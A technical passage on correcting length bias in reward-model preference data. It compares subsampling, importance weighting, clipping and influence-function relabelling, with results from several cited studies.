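With 12 pairs in every cell, balancing would drop about 23% of the data even if none of the features affected the label. Real pairs would be spread unevenly, with many cells nearly empty, and a cell that has pairs on only one side loses all of them. Exact balancing is therefore practical for perhaps two or three coarse features. With more features, a model of how they jointly predict the label can supply weights instead, although weighting also reduces the effective sample size.

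### A partial version

A developer may want to reduce an imbalance without eliminating it, for instance because some of the preference for length is probably legitimate. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* uses a method that allows this. It divides the pairs into two groups, those where the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one and those where it is shorter. If $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the groups' shares of the dataset, the first group's share of the training sample is

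$$\hat f^{+} = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau}+e^{f^-/\tau}} = \sigma\left(\frac{f^+-f^-}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the sample is. In the 10,000-pair example, $f^+$ is 60.8%. A temperature of 1 lowers the share to 55.4%, roughly halving the imbalance, and a temperature of 5 lowers it to 51.1%. Low temperatures make the imbalance worse, and a temperature of 0.2 raises the share to 74.6%. When the imbalance is mild, a temperature close to 0.5 leaves it unchanged, so reducing it substantially takes a value well above that.

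A second setting, the sampling ratio, fixes how much of the dataset to draw. The paper uses 30%, which would be 3,000 pairs in the example. At a temperature of 1, 1,661 of them would come from the first group and 1,339 from the second. Even a fully balanced sample would need only 1,500 pairs from each group at this ratio, and the scarcer group has 3,920, enough for ratios up to 78.4%. But the method doesn't bin pairs by gap, so pairs with large gaps stay skewed, as they do with an overall split.

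Discarding 70% of the pairs is more acceptable here than usual, because the resulting reward models only help choose data. Each learns one criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, and together they identify pairs whose labels conflict with the other criteria. The final policy then trains on a selection from the whole dataset.

The paper combines balanced sampling with a length penalty in the loss, so it is unclear how much the sampling contributed. Removing only the penalty lowered one policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.8% to 11.7%, which suggests that sampling alone left some length bias in place. Removing both gave mixed results when a language model judged the policies' answers against a baseline's. On a scale where 1 means equal to the baseline, the score fell from 1.24 to 1.19 for policies trained on 30% of the data but rose from 1.22 to 1.27 for those trained on 50%. The paper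 attributes such increases to the judge's preference for longer answers.

### Balancing three datasets

Singhal and colleagues applied the full algorithm to WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and trained reward models on the balanced data. The retained-share formula implies that they kept at most 89%, 81% and 74% of the pairs, respectively. They tested accuracy on held-out pairs that they had not balanced, and measured the correlation between length and score within each prompt, as before.

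| Dataset | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, original data | Correlation, balanced data | Always picking the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 55.7% |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 63.1% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the bias but also nearly all of the reward model's ability to predict preferences. Its accuracy was 52.6%, only about two standard errors above chance, since the standard error is 1.25 percentage points with about 1,600 test pairs. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy stayed well above chance. On RLCD, accuracy fell by seven points and the correlation hardly changed.

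They then trained policies with PPO using the balanced reward models, and used OpenAI models prompted to imitate human annotators to compare the outputs with those of the ordinary PPO policy on 500 prompts. They give no policy result for WebGPT.

| | Before PPO | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, balanced reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack: average tokens | 203 | 257 | 148 |
| Stack: win rate against ordinary PPO | 42% | 50% | 57% |
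| RLCD: average tokens | 59 | 94 | 82 |
| RLCD: win rate against ordinary PPO | 37% | 50% | 44% |

The Stack result is the best evidence for subsampling. The policy trained with the balanced reward model gave answers 42% shorter than the ordinary policy's and still won more often, even though the simulated annotators may favour long answers. The balanced reward model was eight points less accurate on the test pairs than the ordinary one, so it would have looked like a failure if judged by accuracy alone. On RLCD, training with the balanced reward model still improved the starting policy, but by less than training with the ordinary one did.

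### A second attempt on WebGPT

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the procedure on WebGPT with the same ten-token bins and a different base model, Vicuna-7B. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%, a much smaller loss than Singhal and colleagues found. The correlation between length and score went from 0.51 to −0.11.

The paper also reports failure rates on two subsets. According to the appendix, a pair is "length-neutral" if the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one, and "length-sensitive" otherwise. Balancing cut failures from 64% to 37% on the length-neutral subset but raised them from 19% to 44% on the length-sensitive one. The paper introduces these names for queries that call for a direct answer and queries where people want detail, but the subsets in its experiments depend only on the label.

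Any reward model that favours long responses will do well on pairs that the longer response won and badly on the rest, so reducing this preference will move the two failure rates towards each other. The increase from 19% to 44% therefore doesn't show that balancing harmed performance on a particular type of prompt. The balanced model does slightly favour shorter responses, since it now fails more often when the longer response was chosen than when the shorter one was.

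In PPO training, that slight lean had a large effect. Responses averaged 198 tokens before training, 261 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 125 after training with the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy's answer on 25% of prompts and the ordinary policy's on 45%, and called the rest ties. The starting policy won only 16% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 50%, so training with the balanced reward model did improve the policy. The balanced policy's losses may also be partly due to a bias in GPT-4o toward longer answers. Even so, an average length far below the starting policy's suggests overcorrection.

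### What the lost accuracy means

Accuracy could fall because the model has fewer pairs to learn from, or because it can no longer use length as a shortcut on test pairs where the shortcut works. Training on a random sample of the same size would separate these explanations, but neither study's comparison includes this. Bu and colleagues did test ODIN, which keeps every pair and separates length from quality inside the reward model. Its accuracy was 57.9%, slightly below the balanced model's, so most of the drop on WebGPT probably comes from losing the shortcut.

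Judging by the failure rates, the ordinary model would score about 58% and the balanced one about 59% on a test set with equal numbers of longer-wins and shorter-wins pairs. The balanced model loses three points only because the actual test set has the same imbalance as the original training data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) interprets a similar drop from a different method as a sign that the model has discarded the shortcut.

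Whether subsampling helps depends on why longer responses win. In the previous section's padding example, where annotators reward length itself, the large-gap group has 1,600 pairs where the longer response won, 950 of them labeled correctly, and 400 where the shorter one won, 350 of them labeled correctly. Shorter responses had to overcome the annotators' bias to win, so the labels favoring them are more likely to be correct. Balancing keeps all 400 of those pairs and a random quarter of the pairs where the longer response won, which raises the share of correct labels from 65% to 73%.

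Even in the scenario where balancing is most justified, making longer responses win 50% of the time leaves them a small advantage at equal quality. Among large-gap pairs, balancing lowers the better response's win rate from 95% to 83% when it is longer and raises it from 35% to 68% when it is shorter.

If longer responses win because they contain more useful information, the preference labels are correct both before and after balancing. Subsampling still leaves the reward model with less training data and removes the cue that a longer response is probably better. Losing that cue mainly hurts models that can't recognise good content, because they have little else to rely on.

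### Why the datasets differ

That last distinction is probably the main reason Stack and WebGPT turned out so differently. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack has other features that are easy to learn, and their results support this. In ordinary PPO training, 53% of the gain in reward on Stack remained when they compared outputs of similar length, against 2% on WebGPT. The Stack figure may be inflated because the policy's answers were already close to the maximum length. The reward models for Stack and RLCD also became confident and correct on some training pairs, while the WebGPT model's confidence stayed near zero and its predictions were as likely to be wrong as right.

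Another of their experiments added 25% more pairs, made by recombining existing responses, to give the models an easier feature to learn, relevance to the prompt. In each new pair, the chosen response is one that was originally rejected for that prompt, and the rejected response is a good answer to a different prompt. The correlation with length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy on any of them. On RLCD, this reduced the correlation much more than balancing did. The resulting RLCD policy was no better, though, with a win rate of 44% and longer answers than the ordinary policy's.

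The number of pairs may also matter. Stack had 100,000 training pairs, RLCD 40,000 and WebGPT 18,000, so removing some would hurt training on Stack the least.

The correlation that remains in RLCD needs a different explanation, possibly the way the dataset was made. A language model wrote the chosen and rejected responses under contrasting instructions, so they differ in many ways that may correlate with length. Balancing stops length from predicting the label directly, but the model can still reward engagement or detail, and longer new responses may have more of both. In that case the remaining correlation is indirect and might be partly justified.

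Coarse bins are another possible explanation. A ten-token bin spans more than a fifth of a typical RLCD response, which averages 45 tokens, but only about 4% of a typical Stack response, which averages 236. Balancing on the ratio of the lengths would be an easy way to test this.

The base model makes a difference as well. Bu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other base models and on two further datasets.

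| Base model and test data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, original | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, WebGPT | 62.2% | 59.1% | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, RM-static | 63.4% | 63.3% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 0.36 | −0.05 |

The larger Vicuna model started with the weakest length bias of the three base models and lost the most accuracy, so a bigger model does not necessarily learn better features once length is no longer a useful cue. RM-static, a subset of HH-RLHF, is the only case where balancing caused almost no loss of accuracy. Bu and colleagues describe RM-static and Stack as out-of-distribution tests, so the last two rows reflect how a reward model transfers to new data more than the effect of balancing those datasets.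 The poor Stack figure therefore doesn't contradict the earlier success there.

All of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters. Bu and colleagues also note that in preliminary tests, some combinations of model and dataset showed no exploitation of length. Subsampling in those cases would discard pairs without any benefit.

### Keeping only the pairs that the shorter response won

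When longer responses win too often, a more drastic option is to train only on pairs where the shorter one won. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with DPO in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. From the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, they took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each, one where the chosen response was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, a 13-billion-parameter model, separately on each subset and on the full dataset, then averaged its scores on five benchmarks of maths, instruction following, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness.

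| Training pairs | Average, ordinary DPO | Average, modified loss | Instruction following, ordinary DPO | Instruction following, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.7 | 49.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Chosen always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Chosen always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| All | 52.0 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 |

With ordinary DPO, the model trained on the always-shorter subset collapsed, and its instruction-following score fell from 37.2 to 6.0.

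Length perfectly predicts the preferred response in this subset, although Lu and colleagues describe the subset as erasing length as a distinguishing feature. Length-heuristic agreement is 0%, so a model could label every training pair correctly by picking the shorter response. One-sided selection has replaced a mild bias towards longer responses with an extreme bias towards shorter ones. In a balanced dataset, picking the shorter response would get half the pairs wrong.

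The choice of pairs only partly explains the collapse. DPO's reward for a response sums one term per token, so a long response can affect the loss more than a short one. The modified loss, SamPO, samples the same number of tokens from both responses. The model trained with SamPO on the same pairs, where the preferred response was always shorter, scored 49.7, which was no better than the starting model but avoided the collapse. A separate reward model gives each response a single score instead of summing over tokens, so training it on one-sided data would probably make it prefer short responses without damaging it as severely.

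Lu and colleagues did not train on a balanced set, although they could have built one from the two subsets. Together, these contain 54,000 pairs, and the longer response wins in exactly half of them. To finish balancing the data, they would have had to match the pairs by the size of their length gap.

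## Weighting pairs instead of dropping them

In the 10,000-pair example, subsampling discards 1,200 of the 2,000 pairs with large length gaps. Weighting reaches the same balance while keeping all 2,000. A pair's importance weight is below 1 if the response that won was the more likely winner given the length gap, and above 1 if it was the less likely winner.

### The weight of a pair

The standard formula comes from research on fairness. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to train classifiers on biased records, such as past hiring decisions, without reproducing the bias. Their method, called reweighing, gives each record the weight

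$$w = \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

Each record's weight is how often its combination of group and outcome would occur if the two were independent, divided by how often it actually occurs. In their example, five of ten job applicants are women, and the employer accepted six of the ten. Under independence, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records, but they make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Rejected men are also rarer than expected and get a weight of 2, while accepted men get 0.75 and rejected women get 0.67.

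To apply this to preference pairs, put the two responses of each pair in random order. The length of the first response minus that of the second takes the place of the group, and whether the first response won is the outcome. Because the order is random, the first response wins half the time. If length had no bearing on the label, a given gap and winner would occur together with probability $P(\text{gap}) \times 0.5$. They actually occur with probability $P(\text{gap}) \times P(\text{winner} \mid \text{gap})$, so the weight is

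$$w = \frac{0.5}{P(\text{winner} \mid \text{gap})}$$

The random order matters. If the outcome were "the longer response won" and the group were the size of the length gap, independence would only require the same win rate at every gap size, and longer responses would still win 60.8% of the time.

The longer response wins 80% of the large-gap pairs. The pairs it wins therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the pairs the shorter response wins get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

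| Length gap | Longer wins | Weight | Shorter wins | Weight | Total weight on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,080 | 0.96 | 1,920 | 1.04 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 2,400 | 0.83 | 1,600 | 1.25 | 2,000 |
| Large | 1,600 | 0.625 | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 |

The weights average 1, so the learning rate needs no adjustment. Large-gap pairs still carry a fifth of the total weight, whereas subsampling cut their share of the data to a tenth.

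Weighting has the same target as subsampling, so it is justified or harmful in the same cases. The two differ in how much noise they add.

### How much information survives

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavy pairs have more say in the result. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted pairs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

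In the example, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 11,298, so the effective sample size is about 8,850. Subsampling leaves 7,840 pairs, but they include too few large gaps. Reweighting them to restore the original mix of gap sizes would reduce their effective sample size to about 7,060.

In a single bin where the more likely winner wins a share $p$ of the pairs, weighting retains $4p(1-p)$ of the bin's information and subsampling retains $2(1-p)$.

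| Share won by the likelier side | Retained by weighting | Retained by subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 60% | 96% | 80% |
| 80% | 64% | 40% |
| 90% | 36% | 20% |
| 95% | 19% | 10% |

Weighting keeps $2p$ times as much as subsampling, which is always more but never twice as much. Both methods rely on the same 400 large-gap pairs for evidence about when a shorter response should win, but weighting uses all 1,600 pairs on the other side, while subsampling uses only 400. At the mild imbalances typical of preference data, weighting loses almost nothing.

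The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb for a neural network, but it is exact in a simple case. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear regression on data from two groups that differ only by a constant. Weighting the groups to an even split multiplies the variance term in the paper's large-sample approximation by $1/(4p(1-p))$, the inverse of the retained share above.

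### Weights for several features at once

Subsampling on more than two or three features leaves too few pairs in each cell. Weighting can avoid cells by using a propensity model, which here estimates how likely the observed winner was to win, given only the surface features of the two responses.

The logistic regression from the audit can do this job. For each pair, take the fitted coefficients $\beta_k$ and the feature gaps $\Delta_k$ (chosen minus rejected), and compute the log-odds that style alone gave to the actual winner:

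$$s = \sum_k \beta_k \Delta_k, \qquad w = \frac{0.5}{\sigma(s)} = \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{2}$$

Suppose that being much longer adds 1.39 to a response's log-odds, and that being the only one with a list adds 0.5.

| Winner | Log-odds from style | Estimated chance of winning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, with the only list | 1.89 | 87% | 0.58 |
| Longer, against a list | 0.89 | 71% | 0.71 |
| Shorter, with the only list | −0.89 | 29% | 1.72 |
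| Shorter, against a list | −1.89 | 13% | 3.81 |

No weight falls below 0.5, however predictable the winner was. There is no upper limit.

The accuracy of the weights depends on the model used to compute them. In the earlier split by prompt type, the longer response won 75% of the requests for explanations and 46.6% of the factual questions. A model that ignored prompt type would give a weight of 0.82 to every pair that the longer response won and 1.28 to every other pair. After weighting, the longer response would still hold 66% of the weight on explanations, and its share on factual questions would drop to 36%. Adding a term to the model for the interaction of length and prompt type fixes this case. It makes sense to repeat the whole audit on the weighted data to check that agreement is close to 50% within each gap size and each prompt type that matters.

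A more powerful propensity model is not always better. A large language model that read both responses would predict the winner partly from their quality. Weights based on its predictions would balance out differences in quality as well as style, leaving the reward model with little to learn. Limiting the propensity model to a short list of surface features prevents this, except where those features reflect quality.

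### Clipping and overlap

Suppose that in 500 of 10,000 pairs, the responses differ so much in style that the more elaborate one wins 99% of the time, and that in the other 9,500 the likelier response wins 60% of the time. The plainer response wins in only five of the 500 pairs, and each of those five gets a weight of 50. Together they count as much as the other 495, and they reduce the effective sample size of the whole dataset to about 4,440. If one of the five is an annotation mistake, it does as much damage as 50 mistakes in pairs with a weight of 1. In a training batch of 64 where the other weights are about 1, that pair would supply 44% of the total weight.

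The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. In this example, a maximum of 5 raises the effective sample size to about 9,420. But among the 500 extreme pairs, 91% of the weight still falls on those where the more elaborate response was preferred, so most of the imbalance there remains.

Some imbalance can be worth accepting even without extreme weights. Holstege and colleagues show that full correction is usually not the best choice with a limited amount of data, because beyond some point the added variance outweighs the bias removed. In their regression, if the larger group makes up a share $p_{\text{data}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{target}}$ of the intended distribution, the best share to give it is

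$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{target}} + \eta\, p_{\text{data}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\, p_{\text{data}}(1-p_{\text{data}})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of features, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, and $a_1 - a_0$ the difference between the groups. Suppose one group makes up 80% of the data but 50% of the target, there are 99 features, and the noise variance and group difference both equal 1. With 2,000 examples, the best share for that group is 57%, which gives it a weight of 0.71 and the other group 2.14. Matching the target exactly would require weights of 0.625 and 2.5. With 200 examples, the best share is 73%, which means correcting very little.

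A reward model is not a linear regression, so this formula shouldn't be used to choose an exact setting. But it gives the right intuition that the correction should be weaker when pairs are few or labels are noisy. In practice, a developer can try several correction strengths and compare them on held-out data. Holstege and colleagues similarly tune the weights on a validation set. This improved on the standard weights on image and text benchmarks, with the largest gains when the dataset or its smallest groups were small.

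Neither clipping nor tuning helps if one outcome is missing altogether. If the longer response won every pair with a length gap above 500 tokens, no weights could balance those pairs, because there would be none won by the shorter response to weight up. The set that Lu and colleagues built from UltraFeedback has this problem at every gap, because the chosen response was always shorter. Weighting requires that longer and shorter responses each win some pairs at every gap, and often enough that the result doesn't depend on a few labels.

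A related condition applies to the content of the responses. Every combination of the features that affect preferences must have some chance of appearing in the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) borrows this condition from causal inference, where it is called positivity or overlap. In one of its examples, complete answers are almost never short, so the dataset offers little evidence about how much people value completeness and brevity separately.

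They measured how much weak overlap harms reward models on UltraFeedback, using its scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, used it to label pairs, and built training sets that varied in the correlation between the two scores. They then tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation as the training set, and on pairs with a negative correlation.

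| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data barely changed, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. In UltraFeedback itself, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63. Every combination was possible in these training sets, but some were rare, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the drop to the statistical difficulty of learning from rare cases. Weighting can make those cases count for more, but it can't create more of them. The paper therefore recommends collecting data in which researchers vary the features deliberately.

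### Why weights can fade

Weighting can also lose its effect when training runs long. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats and dogs apart, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After enough passes through the data, networks trained with very different weights made similar predictions. The same happened when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

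The logistic loss explains why weights can lose their influence as training continues. Each pair's gradient is scaled by its weight times one minus the probability the model gives the correct label. When the chosen response leads by a wide margin $m$, this factor is roughly $w e^{-m}$. Weights of 2.5 and 0.625 differ by a factor of four, and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the two pairs have equal influence when the heavier one's margin is 1.39 points larger. That difference is large when typical margins are about one point. But a network that can fit every training label keeps lowering its loss by widening all the margins, and at 30 points a difference of 1.39 is negligible.

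If a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the separating boundary farthest from its nearest examples, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of how the weights' effect fades in deep networks.

Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout did not. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which keeps the model's margins from growing without limit. Subsampling changed the predictions even without regularisation, because a removed example has no influence on the model, whereas down-weighting an example only delays its influence.

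Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that subsampling groups to equal size can work much better than weighting them equally when the network is large. One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people are men. With equal group weights, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%. When they subsampled the groups to equal size instead, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, using only 3.4% of the images.

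Their explanation is that a large network tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. It can predict hair colour from gender and memorise the few blond men, or it can learn to recognise blond hair and memorise all the photographs where the hair is hard to judge. With few blond men, the first option requires less memorising, and giving those men a larger weight doesn't change how many there are to memorise. Subsampling changes the comparison because it removes most of the examples where gender predicts hair colour correctly. A reward model trained for many epochs could likewise score by length and memorise the pairs where the shorter response was preferred.

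How much this matters depends on tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on four image and text datasets, trying 50 combinations of settings for each. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% with weighting and 78.8% with subsampling. Without early stopping and strong regularisation, weighting lost 12 points and subsampling only 1.5. They recommend trying subsampling first, since it is also faster and less sensitive to the settings.

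The results on one of their datasets, MultiNLI, are a warning for preference data. The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" help with only a small part of the data. Both kinds of balancing improved worst-group accuracy by at most two points, while a method that adjusts each group's weight during training according to its current loss improved it by about ten. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that completely removing a mild correlation can do nearly as much harm as good.

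### Reward models trained for one epoch

Developers often train reward models for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, so each pair affects the model once, before the model can memorise it. If the weights multiply the loss, every step follows an estimate of the gradient on the balanced distribution, and the conditions that make the weights' effect fade never arise.

The older experiments fit this reasoning. Under Byrd and Lipton's more extreme weights, BERT's predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In the image experiments, the effect of the weights began to disappear only long after the network had fitted every training example. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues tracked were far from that point, because they had almost no confidence on most of their training pairs. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting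 for Machine Learning* (2024) also notes that weights can still affect generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps.

Preference data is also less skewed than the image datasets. Blond men make up under 1% of the celebrity photographs, while the shorter response won 37% to 44% of pairs in the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was large enough and the misleading feature was informative enough. Groups of pairs with very large length gaps may still meet both conditions.

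So with one epoch, the main reason to subsample is convenience, and weighting should make better use of the data. But the weights need to go into the loss. For training methods that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest drawing examples at random with replacement, in proportion to their weights. With 10,000 draws from the example dataset, a pair with a weight of 0.625 has a 54% chance of never being drawn, so one epoch of weighted sampling loses much of the data that weighting is meant to keep. Idrissi and colleagues make the same point about their own weighted runs. Their best one on the celebrity photographs stopped so early that it had used only 44% of the majority examples.

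The risk of memorisation grows gradually over several epochs. A developer can watch for it by tracking training accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one did. If both accuracies approach 100% while held-out accuracy on the shorter-wins pairs stays low, the model is memorising the shorter-wins pairs in the training set. Some datasets also use the same response in several pairs, so the model is trained on the same text more than once even in a single epoch.

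### A severe test with length alone

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give direct evidence that weighting pairs can change a reward model in one epoch, although they did not use ordinary importance weighting. Their main method weights each pair by its estimated effect on the model's benchmark losses. Those weights were correlated with the length gap, so the researchers tested whether weights based on length alone would work as well.

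They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork dataset. For each pair, they computed $z$, the number of standard deviations by which the gap in word count (chosen minus rejected) exceeded the average gap. They then set the weights to

$$w = \bar\rho - \frac{\sigma_\rho}{|r|}\, z$$

where $\bar\rho = 0.966$ and $\sigma_\rho = 0.563$ are the mean and standard deviation of the main method's weights, and $r = -0.228$ is the correlation of those weights with the length gap. Putting in the numbers gives $w = 0.966 - 2.47z$. The formula applies only to pairs within one standard deviation of the average gap. All other pairs keep a weight of 1.

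| Gap relative to average, in standard deviations | Weight |
|---|---|
| −1 | 3.44 |
| −0.5 | 2.20 |
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.27 |
| 1 | −1.50 |

A negative weight would reward the model for getting the pair wrong. Under the paper's convention, training swaps the pair's labels and uses the absolute value of the weight. If the chosen response is longer and the length difference is nearly one standard deviation above average, the model learns to prefer the shorter response, and this false label has a weight of 1.5. Just past one standard deviation, the pair keeps its original label.

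The reweighing formula never produces anything like this, because its weights are always positive and only balance the pairs that agree with the length heuristic against those that disagree. At 63% agreement, roughly that of RLCD, an overall correction would weight agreeing pairs by 0.79 and disagreeing pairs by 1.35. The length-only test trains the model to prefer shorter responses across a wide range of length gaps, and this preference appears in the results.

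| | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Hard accuracy rose by 30 points, but this gain is misleading on its own because Easy accuracy fell by 41 points and ended up well below Hard accuracy. This reversed order indicates overcorrection. The average of the three splits fell from 66.5% to 61.7%, and the drop on RewardBench 2 suggests that the model also became less accurate on prompts unrelated to RM-Bench.

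Each row comes from a single training run. The changes on Easy and Hard are far too large to be due to chance, since repeated runs on the original data differed by about a point. The 9.4-point loss on RewardBench 2 is less certain. The run on the original data scored 74.0%, but the same setup averaged 77.4% over five runs, so the true loss could be several points larger.

Wang and colleagues describe the test as a probe rather than a tuned length correction, meant to rule out that a trivial use of the length signal in their weights would perform comparably. They note that a sweep over the multiplier $c$ in the simpler formula $w = 1 - cz$ might find a better trade-off. The weights they tested correspond to a $c$ of about 2.6. With the same cutoff at one standard deviation, any $c$ below 1 would keep every weight positive and so leave the annotators' labels unchanged.

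## Weights computed from each pair's effect on the reward model

Weights based on surface features give the same weight to all pairs with the same length gap and winner. In the padding example, a pair that the longer response won on merit gets the same weight, 0.625, as one it won by padding. An alternative is to estimate each pair's effect on a trained reward model. If extra weight on a pair would make the model worse on a test for style bias, the pair gets less weight, whatever its length gap. This method can distinguish pairs that a length rule treats alike, but it takes far more computation, and the results depend largely on the choice of test.

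### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a test would change if one training pair had slightly more weight. Retraining the model once per pair would answer this directly, but that is impractical with tens of thousands of pairs. The estimate needs only the trained model:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_z$$

Here $\nabla \ell_z$ is the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and $\nabla L_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the test loss. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the pair also lowers the test loss, and the influence is negative. A positive influence means that training on the pair raises the test loss. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse accounts for parameters moving further in directions where the training loss is flat.

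Suppose a reward model has only one parameter, a bonus for each extra word. A training pair in which the padded answer won pushes the bonus up. If the correct answer in the test is the shorter one, a higher bonus raises the test loss, so the training pair counts as harmful. The same pair counts as helpful if the correct answer is longer.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this dependence on the test to look for particular biases. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B through an adapter, a small set of 42 million added parameters. They computed gradients only for the adapter and compressed each one from 160 MB to 256 KB. Preparing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing all the influences then took about a minute and a half.

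### Detecting and relabelling biased pairs

To test whether influence can expose length bias, Min and colleagues planted the bias in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by flipping 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. Their test set, called Concise, had 2,629 other pairs in which annotators had chosen the shorter response. Ranking the training pairs by influence separated flipped labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.80. Four other scoring methods, including the model's own confidence in each label, reached about 0.6. For planted sycophancy, ranking by influence gave an AUC of 0.71.

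The length result is less impressive than the comparison suggests. Every planted flip has a longer chosen response, so a rule that flagged all such pairs would catch every flip. If the training pairs resemble the validation pairs, the rule would also flag about 61% of the other pairs, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.7. Using influence to catch 80% of the flips meant flagging a third of the other pairs too. Because flips were rare, only one in seven flagged pairs was a planted flip.

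Some of the others may have been wrong from the start. When Min and colleagues applied the method to the original labels, people judged 47 of the 100 most harmful pairs to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they found 13 mislabelled pairs. Influence is therefore a good way to choose pairs for a person to check, but relabelling all 100 of the most harmful pairs automatically would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong.

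Min and colleagues also retrained the model after flipping the labels of the most harmful pairs.

| Training labels | Accuracy where the shorter response was chosen | Accuracy where the longer response was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Most harmful 3.28% flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| Most harmful 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Most harmful 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% |
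| Original, without planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% |

None of these models predicts preferences well, despite the gain of 14 points in the first column. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy is 47% with the planted bias, 49% after the most flips, and 49% with the original labels. The model with the planted bias already leaned slightly towards shorter responses, and relabelling pushed it further that way. The experiment shows that influence can be used to shift a reward model's length preference, but it gives little evidence that this makes the model more accurate.

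The test set can be small, but it has to resemble the training data. Detection still worked with 50 test pairs from HH-RLHF, but using test pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.62.

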